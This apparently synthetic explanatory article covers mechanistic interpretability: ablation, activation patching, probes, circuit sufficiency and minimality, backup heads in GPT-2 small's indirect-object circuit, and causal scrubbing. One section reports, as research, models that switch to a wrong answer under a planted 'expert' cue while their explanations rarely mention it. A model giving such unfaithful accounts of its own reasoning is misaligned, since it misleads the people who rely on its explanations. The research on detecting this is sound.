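# Explaining a neural network by the smallest representation it causally uses: the standard and its critics

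## Networks, representations and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and training on data determines its numerical settings, called parameters. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network completes a sentence or recognises a face. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers can record every number a network computes on the way from input to output, but they have no agreed way of saying which of those numbers explain a behaviour, or what would count as an explanation.

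Under one demanding standard, researchers explain a network's behaviour by identifying the smallest part of its internal state that they can show the network uses to produce that behaviour. Critics argue that the standard is too strict, or that whether an explanation meets it depends on choices the researcher could have made differently.

### Inside a transformer

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list for the next layer. Each slot in a list is a unit, or neuron, and the number it holds on a given input is its activation. The whole list at one layer is the network's internal state there, also called the activation vector. If the list has d entries, the state is a point h in d-dimensional space.

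Researchers can also divide that space by directions or subspaces instead of unit by unit. A direction is a vector v in this space. When v has length 1, the product v · h measures how far the state h extends along v. The direction (1, 0, 0, ...) picks out the first unit, while (0.6, 0.8, 0, ...) picks out a fixed mixture of the first two. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. Directions and subspaces matter because, as Barez and colleagues explain, many single neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer.

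A representation here is a part or function of the network's internal state that is proposed to carry some piece of information. It may be a set of units, the output of one component, a direction or a subspace. Information is decodable from a state when a trained classifier can predict it from that state, whether or not the network uses it.

Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that researchers now commonly use, in which this running vector is the residual stream and every layer adds something to it. If h is the stream before a layer, the layer does two things:

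h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. For each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens at and before that position, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream there. Heads therefore move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. These equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that does not affect this overall description. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the network gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

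Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the heads and MLPs have contributed so far. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 wrote without any component in between relaying it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charts these connections across whole networks and finds attention heads that communicate across many layers. Researchers can draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and possible influences as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that the subset should be sparse, and notes that researchers also use finer nodes, down to individual neurons.

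Subtracting a head's term from the sum can mislead us about what the head does, because later components are nonlinear functions of the stream and would have computed something else without that term. To find out what difference a part makes, researchers change it and run the rest of the network again.

### A behaviour to explain

The field's standard example is a grammatical task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", an English speaker expects "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

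A three-step procedure solves every such sentence: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small follows this procedure, using a circuit of 26 attention heads. Showing this takes more than showing that the procedure gives the right answers.

Their main measure was the logit difference, here

D = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

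A positive D means that the network gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples the average D was 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. D was positive in 99.3% of the examples, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, with the rest going to other continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since "Mary" can outrank "John" without outranking every other token in the vocabulary. So even for a behaviour this simple, an explanation has to specify which fact about the output it explains.

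Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference for most purposes. A component that raises the logits of both names equally, perhaps because it detects only that a name should come next, doesn't change D. D also changes roughly in proportion to what a component adds to the stream, whereas the same addition can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, D can rise either because the logit for "Mary" rises or because the logit for "John" falls. Damage that only brings the logits closer together can therefore look like an improvement when "John" starts with the higher logit.

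### Ablation

Ablation means replacing part of the internal state with something uninformative. Suppose a researcher suspects one attention head of helping to produce "Mary". The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the network on the sentence and record D.
2. Choose a replacement for the head's output at the final position, the word "to".
3. Run the same sentence again, and put in the replacement when the computation reaches that head.
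4. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream, and compare the new D with the old.

A large fall in D means that the behaviour depended on something in the head's output.

The choice of replacement matters. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. They decided against zero, the obvious choice, because it is arbitrary and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice.

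Averaging removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever stays constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed both the identity of the names and the repetition, but kept the information that a name occurs at a given position. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have kept the repetition, because one name occurs twice in all of them. A third option is to use the head's output on a single other input.

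Ablation is an imprecise way to find out what information a part carries. The state at the final position reflects that the text is English, that a person's name should come next, that the name should not be John, and much else. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that removing a piece of the state harms performance if any of this information was relevant. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing a replacement that changes only one of these things.

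### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the network on one input while copying in part of its state from a run on another. The input that supplies the copied state is the source, and the input on which the network is running is the base. Take two sentences that differ in a single word:

- Good: "When Mary and John went to the shop, **John** gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
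- Bad: "When Mary and John went to the shop, **Mary** gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The second sentence is bad only in the sense that it no longer calls for "Mary". Suppose that D, still the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", is +3 on the good sentence and −3 on the bad one. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

To copy good state into a bad run, the researcher first runs the good sentence and saves the output of the chosen head. The researcher then runs the bad sentence, overwrites that head's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers carry on. Say D comes out at +1.5. A common way to score this, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out, is the share of the gap that the copied state restores:

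(D(patched) − D(bad)) / (D(good) − D(bad)) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75.

A score near 1 means that copying this one piece of state restores most of the behaviour. The score can fall below 0 if the copied state pushes the output the wrong way, or rise above 1 if it overshoots. Researchers call copying state in this direction denoising.

The reverse, noising, copies the head's output from the bad run into the good one. Perhaps D falls only from +3 to +2. The head that restored three quarters of the gap in one direction now destroys a sixth of it in the other, and there is no contradiction in that. Denoising asks whether the copied state is enough to bring the behaviour back, while noising asks whether the behaviour can do without the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two imaginary parts, A and B, that feed a third:

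| How A and B combine | Copy good A into the bad run | Copy bad A into the good run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | No change, because B is still bad | The answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | No change, because B still supplies it |

The invented head behaves as if it had a backup. Real networks have backups too. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name to the output only when an experimenter ablates the heads that normally do so.

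A successful patch also tends to identify less of the mechanism than it appears to. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" forward to the next position, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Copying in that neuron's value from a run that produces "Prize" is enough to restore the answer, because the value already contains the result of the early head's work. The patch therefore doesn't reveal that the head is part of the mechanism. Similarly, copying the entire final state at the last position restores the full output without explaining how the network computed it. Path patching, a finer technique, changes what one component passes to one chosen recipient and leaves its other connections alone, which helps to separate a direct influence from one that runs through a third component.

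The result of a patch also depends on the choice of sentences, because a patch can reveal only parts that register the difference between source and base. In the pair above, the right answer changes from Mary to John, and it also moves from the first name in the sentence to the second. A head that carried only the answer's position would therefore show a strong effect. If the bad sentence is instead "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", the answer is still John, but it is now the first name, as in the good sentence. A head that carried only position would then have no effect, while a head that carried the name itself still would. Both results are correct, but a researcher who tried only one pair could easily give the head the wrong label.

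*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the corruption method or the measure of success can lead to different conclusions about the same network. It recommends swapping tokens, as in the pairs above. Tentative evidence suggests that some other corruption methods push the model outside its normal range of behaviour, which would make the results hard to trust.

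### What "mechanistic" has meant

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. The guiding analogy was reverse engineering. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program has to work out how the memory divides into variables and what each one stands for, without the original variable names.

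The word has since spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, the steps inside it that turn input into output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** whatever comes from the community that grew up around the term, much of it drawn in by worries about AI safety.
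- **Broad cultural:** all research on AI interpretability.

They add that some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field would fail that test. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) also favour a causal definition of "mechanism", arguing that it makes the field's main task more precise, though they grant that the field does not enforce it.

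The demand for the smallest representation that a network causally uses belongs to the narrow technical sense. It consists of four conditions that come from separate lines of work, so the combined list is a reconstruction, not any one author's definition. Mueller and colleagues, for instance, ask for sparsity, generality, selectivity and faithfulness, which only partly overlap with these four. The conditions are relative to a task family, meaning the tasks, inputs and input pairs that a researcher intends the explanation to cover. They also need a tolerance, meaning how far the behaviour may depart from the original before the explanation counts as failed.

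- **Sufficiency:** the behaviour survives, within the tolerance, when an experimenter keeps the representation and ablates the rest.
- **Controllability:** setting the representation to a new value changes the output as the explanation predicts.
- **Natural mediation:** in ordinary runs, the input's effect on the output passes through the representation, at values the network itself produces.
- **Minimality:** no smaller representation meets the other three conditions.

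## The case for requiring causal use

### The combined standard

A researcher can test the four conditions only after specifying which inputs, values and interventions they cover. Let D(x) be a number that measures the network's behaviour on input x, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Let X be the set of inputs in the task family, and let P be its set of pairs (b, s), where b is the base and s is the source. Let ε be the tolerance, and let r(x) be the value of the candidate representation R when the network runs normally on x.

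D(x; R = v) is the network's behaviour on x when an experimenter sets R to v and leaves the rest alone. D(x; rest = u) is its behaviour when R keeps its normal value and the experimenter replaces the rest with u. "The rest" means everything else in the layer's state if R is a subspace at one layer, and all the other components if R is a circuit. The explanation must also supply a prediction G(x, v) of the network's behaviour on x when R is set to v.

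- **Sufficiency:** for every x in X and every replacement u from an agreed set, |D(x; rest = u) − D(x)| ≤ ε.
- **Controllability:** for every x in X and every v in an agreed range, |D(x; R = v) − G(x, v)| ≤ ε.
- **Natural mediation:** for every pair (b, s) in P, |[D(b; R = r(s)) − D(b)] − [D(s) − D(b)]| ≤ ε.
- **Minimality:** on a stated measure of size, no representation smaller than R meets the other three conditions for the same X, P and ε.

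In the mediation formula, the left-hand bracket is the indirect effect of switching R alone, and the right-hand bracket is the total effect of switching the whole input. Suppose the correct completion is "Mary" for the base sentence and "John" for the source. Copying R from the source run into the base run should give the logit difference that the source sentence gets on its own. For a subspace at one layer, this is the same experiment as sufficiency when the replacement u comes from another input in the family, but a different one when u is zero or an average.

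This reconstructed standard is probably closest to the definition of a "causally complete" world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). A network's internal model of the world is causally complete if its value completely determines the network's output, so that anyone who edits it can predict the result. The paper calls this a strong condition that ChatGPT is unlikely to meet, though small networks trained on synthetic tasks might.

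The words "for every" also set a strict requirement. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies them literally, using verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with a vision network across a continuous region of inputs or a continuous range of patched values. Most experiments test a sample and report an average, which can hide failures on particular inputs.

The argument for the standard has four premises:

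1. An explanation of a behaviour should support predictions about what happens when something changes.
2. A network can contain information that plays no part in the behaviour.
3. Only interventions can separate the information a network uses from the information that is merely present.
4. Without minimality, the whole network passes every test and explains nothing.

### Explanation and change

Mueller and colleagues start from David Lewis's account of causation, on which E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. On this account, someone who says that GPT-2 small answers "Mary" because certain heads copied that name to the output is also claiming that the answer would have been "John" had the heads copied "John". A list of correlations doesn't imply any such claim. It may predict new cases that resemble the old ones, but it gives no reason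 to expect those predictions to hold after someone edits the network or after the inputs change in a way that breaks the correlation.

Philosophical accounts of representation have a similar requirement. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as representing a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses it, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example in which an internal variable registers whether two faces show the same expression. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the variable to "different", the output is wrong in the same way it would be if the network had misjudged the faces.

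In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. Some require only that a state carry information, others that the information be useful or in a usable format, and others that the state affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues deny that the stricter notions are necessarily more correct. In their example, information about wall texture doesn't help a rat find food in a maze, but it would help the rat find a good place to climb out. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know what a network could learn to do next has good reason to study information that the network doesn't currently use.

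The premise therefore holds only for explanations of a particular behaviour over a particular task family. Within those limits it is hard to reject, although some researchers care more about whether a tool works than whether it explains anything.

### Present but unused

A probe is a classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal state. Researchers once took high probe accuracy as evidence that the network relied on the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this assumption in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) on BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it read, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words.

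BERT initially predicted the target word with 94% accuracy. Erasing coarse parts of speech (noum, verb and so on) cut this to 62%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Erasing information about where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy, even though a probe had read that information with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure, but six is too few to establish a general pattern. When the target word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, erasing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random erasure did. A property that seems unused may therefore be one that BERT hardly uses at the layer and in the setting tested.

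A state can also affect a network's answer when a probe reads it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in simple images and keeps one vector for each patch of the image. In the middle layers, a probe did much worse at reading the total count from the vector of a single object than it did in the final layers. Yet replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count could change the answer from 1 to 2 or back. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but the same replacement no longer changed the answer. Someone who searched for the mechanism by probe accuracy would therefore have looked in the wrong layers.

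In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each feature would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

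Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number of features ablated. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random sets flipped about 1%. On statements not used to rank the features, the shared features still flipped more answers than the probe-only ones, but the gap was much smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%.

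The main objection to this evidence is that deleting what a probe reads may not delete the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on formal tasks such as parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), removed the direction a probe had found, and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe did as well as the old one in every case Jiang checked. On parity and a second task, removing that one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they made little use of the information. Jiang then repeated the deletion many times, as Elazar and colleagues had done. This reduced accuracy above chance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by under 4%. Two larger pretrained networks lost 71% and 89% on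 parity, though results varied widely between training runs and some information was still readable.

Other attempts to erase information from a network have also failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that after researchers removed the subspace that seemed to carry the language of a text, a new probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), trying to erase the label that the model had to predict left performance mostly unaffected, which makes sense only if the erasure had failed.

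Much of the evidence for unused information is therefore weaker than it looked. Tiwari and colleagues removed a limited set of features, so much of the information about truth probably survived. Their result shows that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor predictor of whether it drives the answer, but it doesn't show that Gemma ignores truth. The phrase-boundary result is stronger because Elazar and colleagues kept erasing until linear probes failed, though a nonlinear trace could remain. Jiang also found one training run in which the network still solved the task after a successful erasure, with a new probe scoring 51.4% against 50% for chance. Networks can therefore contain information they don't use, but nobody knows how common this is.

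### What observation cannot settle

Jiang's simplest example also supports the third premise. Suppose an internal state writes the same bit y twice, as (y, y). In network A the later layers read only the left-hand copy, and in network B only the right-hand one. Every recorded activation and the accuracy of every probe are identical in the two networks. But if an experimenter changes the left-hand copy, only A's output changes.

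Researchers can tell without an experiment that B doesn't use the left-hand copy, because they can read in the parameters that B gives it a weight of zero. From that weight they calculate what would happen if the copy changed, which is still a fact about an intervention. The premise should therefore say that only facts about interventions separate use from presence, however researchers come to know them. In a network with dozens of nonlinear layers, running the experiment is usually the practical way to find out.

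Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, put this in terms of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions by the evidence they need. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the rung above. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
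|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations correlate with refusal? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | In that run, this change would have caused a refusal | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

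Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT has a large effect, according to figures published by Elazar and colleagues. Proponents of requiring causal use say the effect would be minimal and use this case to illustrate the gap between association and intervention, but phrase boundaries are a better example.

Sufficiency, controllability and natural mediation are claims about interventions across a whole task family. None of them implies that the network produces the behaviour only through R. Joshi and colleagues also stress this limit of patching.

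Their treatment of the counterfactual rung is more debatable. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone asks what it would have output if layer 5 had held its state from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's recipe is to infer the hidden factors behind the observed run, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching only makes the change, because it lacks a structural model to support the other steps. This would be a serious gap with a medical patient, since nobody can observe everything that affected the patient's recovery. But a network that runs without randomness has no such hidden factors. The input and the parameters determine everything, so rerunning the prompt with the new layer-5 state arguably answers the question. Patching can't settle a counterfactual about concepts, such as what the model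 would have output had it "taken the city to be Rome", because that depends on which activations count as the concept. Joshi and colleagues list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open question.

Interventions can also be inconclusive, because one with no effect may mean either that the network doesn't use the information or only that the intervention was a bad one. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers pushed a model's state along the direction that should most change a probe's reading of its coming answer. To check the method, they first applied the push at the place where the model gives its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They drew no conclusion, as they had planned to do if this check failed.

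### Why size has to count

If R is the network's entire internal state, sufficiency holds automatically because nothing is left to ablate. Mediation holds because copying the whole state from the source run reproduces the source's output exactly. Controllability holds because the prediction G can be whatever the network computes from the new state. Jiang's experiments contain a milder case, in which copying the full state at one position in a late layer restored about 98% of the behaviour on two tasks.

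The standard has a real problem, because a smaller representation is not always a better explanation. In the last layer of a transformer, leaving normalisation aside, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the extent of the state along a single direction. That direction is sufficient for the behaviour, gives complete control over it and mediates every effect of the input, and nothing with fewer dimensions could do the same. But an explanation based on it amounts to saying only that the network prefers "Mary" because "Mary" scores higher.

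A researcher can prevent this result by choosing in advance which depth of the network to examine, or by requiring a representation for each step of a proposed algorithm. Either fix seems reasonable, but it gives the researcher another choice to make, in addition to task family and tolerance. The fourth premise establishes that a standard needs some limit on size, but not that the smallest candidate anywhere in the network is the one that explains the behaviour.

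### Two other lists of conditions

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks whether a language model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. The experiments add to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying that an expert had concluded in favour of a wrong option. With this sentence added, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

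Three findings might suggest that the explanation nonetheless uses this cue: a few components account for most of the cue's effect, copying internal state from the answering run changes the explanation, or the option the expert named can be read from a direction in the state. Eftekharizadeh argues that each finding could arise for reasons unrelated to the cue. Each therefore needs a control that removes the cue's identity but otherwise keeps the procedure as similar as possible, and only the excess over that control counts as evidence.

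In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a linear fit recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Erasing the recovered direction shifted the model's next-word probabilities by 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself did. This effect was small but statistically clear, and larger than that of random directions drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, above the 50% limit that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. One smaller model passed the test on one measure, but the edit along its cue direction was roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could itself account for the difference.

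This standard requires only that a variable make some specific contribution, whereas natural mediation requires R to carry nearly all of the effect. The Llama direction would fail natural mediation even without scrambled labels, because copying in its value from a run with a different cue had no detectable effect. Scrambled controls matter most for partial effects, which many interpretability papers report. Eftekharizadeh also has a rule, missing from the four conditions, that a failed test means "not established" for the pathway tested and never that the network doesn't use the information.

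Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, set conditions for a different object. Some methods let a language model reason in vectors instead of written steps, and Seddik and Fard ask when such a vector deserves to replace the text. They require four properties:

- **Causality:** putting the vector in place of the written reasoning leaves the probabilities of all later text unchanged.
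- **Minimality:** among vectors that keep a required amount of information about the output, this one keeps the least about the input. If a question about whether 13 is prime comes with a stray sentence about *Hamlet*, the vector should drop *Hamlet*.
- **Separability:** outputs with different meanings have distinguishable vectors.
- **Stability:** outputs that differ only in wording share a vector, and the vector for a question preserves how likely the model was to give each possible answer.

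They prove that no three of these properties imply the fourth. For a finite set of inputs and the strictest settings, having all four is equivalent to meeting their definition of a valid space of thoughts. None of the six methods they audited achieved minimality. Two methods that train the model to reason in vectors had the other three properties, while the three methods without such training had none of the four.

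Baker and colleagues use "causality" to mean something close to sufficiency. Their list has no criterion for controllability, since none of their tests involves setting the vector to a new value and predicting the result. They also define minimality by the amount of information a representation carries, a sense they trace to machine-learning theory, whereas circuit researchers usually count components. The two measures can rank the same candidates in opposite orders, because a single direction can carry a lot of irrelevant information while a thousand neurons can all carry the same bit.

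Seddik and Fard also use the output text as their reference point for a minimal representation, which raises a problem similar to the one with the last-layer logit difference. That may be acceptable for a vector meant to stand in for reasoning that has already happened, but an explanation of how the network reached the answer has to include something earlier in the computation.

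## Sufficiency of a representation

To measure sufficiency, researchers keep the representation, ablate everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives on average. They usually call the result faithfulness. Let F(M) be the average of D in the intact network M, F(R) its average when only R keeps its normal values, and F(∅) its average when nothing does. Then

share recovered = (F(R) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

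*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula, which gives a perfect circuit a score of 1. Others divide F(R) by F(M), which gives the same result if the fully ablated network assigns the possible answers equal probability.

Necessity and completeness are different properties. R is necessary if ablating only R destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing any combination of its parts from both the circuit and the whole network leaves the two with about the same D. A circuit that omits a spare part fails this test, because only the network can fall back on the spare. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, instead measure "completeness" by removing the circuit and checking that the behaviour collapses, which is a test of necessity.

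### Two copies of one bit

Take a network that receives a random bit x, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two hidden units each copy it, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x. The output is h₁ OR h₂, which is 1 if at least one unit is 1, so it always equals x. Whether h₁ is sufficient depends on what the experimenter puts in h₂:

| Replacement for h₂ | Output | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | None |
| 1 | Always 1 | Half the time |
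| Its value on another random input, x′ | x OR x′ | A quarter of the time (when x = 0 and x′ = 1) |
| Its mean, 0.5 | Depends on how the network computes OR | None, or half the time |

Measured by accuracy instead of D, h₁ recovers 100% of the behaviour under zero ablation but only 50% under resampling, which fills the rest of the network with values from another input. Accuracy under resampling is 75%, halfway between 100% and the 50% that a fully resampled network would get. Zero ablation scores higher only because 0 happens to be the value at which an OR gate ignores an input.

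The mean-ablation score in the last row depends entirely on the output threshold. Suppose the output is 1 whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds a threshold t. Any t from 0 up to but not including 1 computes OR correctly. In ordinary runs the sum is always 0 or 2, so the choice of t within this range never changes the output. But when mean ablation sets h₂ to 0.5, the output is wrong whenever x = 0 if t is below 0.5, and never wrong otherwise.

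Redundancy causes further problems. Under zero ablation, h₁ and h₂ are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, because zeroing either one alone doesn't change the output. The circuit {h₁} is also incomplete, because removing h₁ leaves the circuit empty, while the full network still gives the right answer through h₂. Even a perfect sufficiency score doesn't guarantee that changing a representation will change the output. When x is 1, changing h₁ from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1 because h₂ is still 1.

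Chen and colleagues generalise the point to circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum. They prove that the smallest circuit with the best sufficiency score keeps every connection into an AND gate but only one into each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage keeps every connection into an OR gate but only one into each AND gate. A search for small, sufficient circuits will therefore tend to discard backups. Chen and colleagues suggest searching once by noising and once by denoising, because each fully recovers a kind of gate that the other can miss. Comparing the results shows which kind of gate each connection belongs to. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

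### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for indirect object identification, which was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt until then to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Its 26 heads, each counted only at the token positions where it acts, make up 1.1% of all the pairs of head and position in GPT-2 small. In the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) then steer later heads' attention away from John, and name-mover heads copy the name they still attend to. Four other classes of head support these steps, serve as backups or, unexpectedly, make the right answer less likely.

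Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they kept the circuit and mean-ablated the other heads. The average D fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. The 26 heads are sufficient only with the MLPs, all of which this test left in place. In a separate trial, removing every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

The completeness test compared the circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the two. But when Wang and colleagues searched head by head for the subset with the largest gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original D. They acknowledged that the circuit had failed its hardest test.

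To test minimality, Wang and colleagues checked whether removing each head made a difference once some other set of heads was gone. It always did, though for some heads the difference was as small as 1% of the original D. This shows that the circuit contains no useless heads, but not that a smaller circuit would be insufficient. In fact, a smaller "naive" circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, was more faithful, with a D within 0.1 of the full model's.

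Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer may be part of the reason. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for the heads that models use in low-resource languages, reports a similar problem under zero ablation. For one Llama model, an alternative set of heads often preserved the behaviour best when kept alone, yet removing that set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. A set of heads can therefore score high on sufficiency because keeping it alone removes other heads that interfere with the behaviour.

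The circuit did support one successful prediction. It works by detecting duplicates, so a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

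### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads by accident, when they ablated all three regular name movers and D fell by only 5%. When Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), D fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to D rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Ordinary ablation has trouble finding such heads, because a backup that is doing nothing yet looks just like a head that never does anything. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the regular heads, and score it by how much its effect grows:

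growth = (effect of ablating the head after removing the regular heads) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model).

In the OR network, zeroing h₂ causes no errors while h₁ is present, but causes errors half the time when h₁ is removed. An irrelevant unit would score 0 in both cases. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time on this score. The best attribution method that used only the intact model achieved 67%.

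Gong and colleagues also checked that the top eight heads on their list compensate for the loss of the regular name movers. They removed the name movers and fixed these eight heads at their outputs from ordinary runs, which kept them from compensating. D fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight. When they added the eight heads to a circuit without backups, the mismatch between the circuit's response and the model's fell from 0.47 to 0.24. They measured this mismatch for only one kind of damage, the loss of the name movers. The researcher also has to specify which heads have failed before the method can search for their replacements.

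Backups also expose a weakness in sufficiency itself. Without its three regular name movers, GPT-2 small still keeps 89% of D (2.29 of 2.57). It would count as slightly more faithful than the published circuit, although it lacks the heads that normally write the name. Sufficiency shows that a set of parts can produce the behaviour under ablation, but those may not be the parts that usually produce it.

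### Causal scrubbing

The share of behaviour recovered does not show whether the researcher has correctly described what the kept parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the description as well, by making every swap of internal values that should be harmless if the description is right. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must output whether either of the first two exceeds 3.

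1. State the hypothesis as a diagram: part A tests the first number, part B tests the second, part D combines the two results, and part C and the third number do nothing useful.
2. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). According to the hypothesis, D should represent "yes".
3. Work backwards from the output. Draw another input for which D should also represent "yes", say (2, 9, 1). For this input, A should represent "no" and B "yes".
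4. For A, draw a fresh input whose first number is 3 or less. For B, draw one whose second number is above 3. For C, draw any input at all. Within A and B, replace the numbers that the hypothesis calls irrelevant in the same way.
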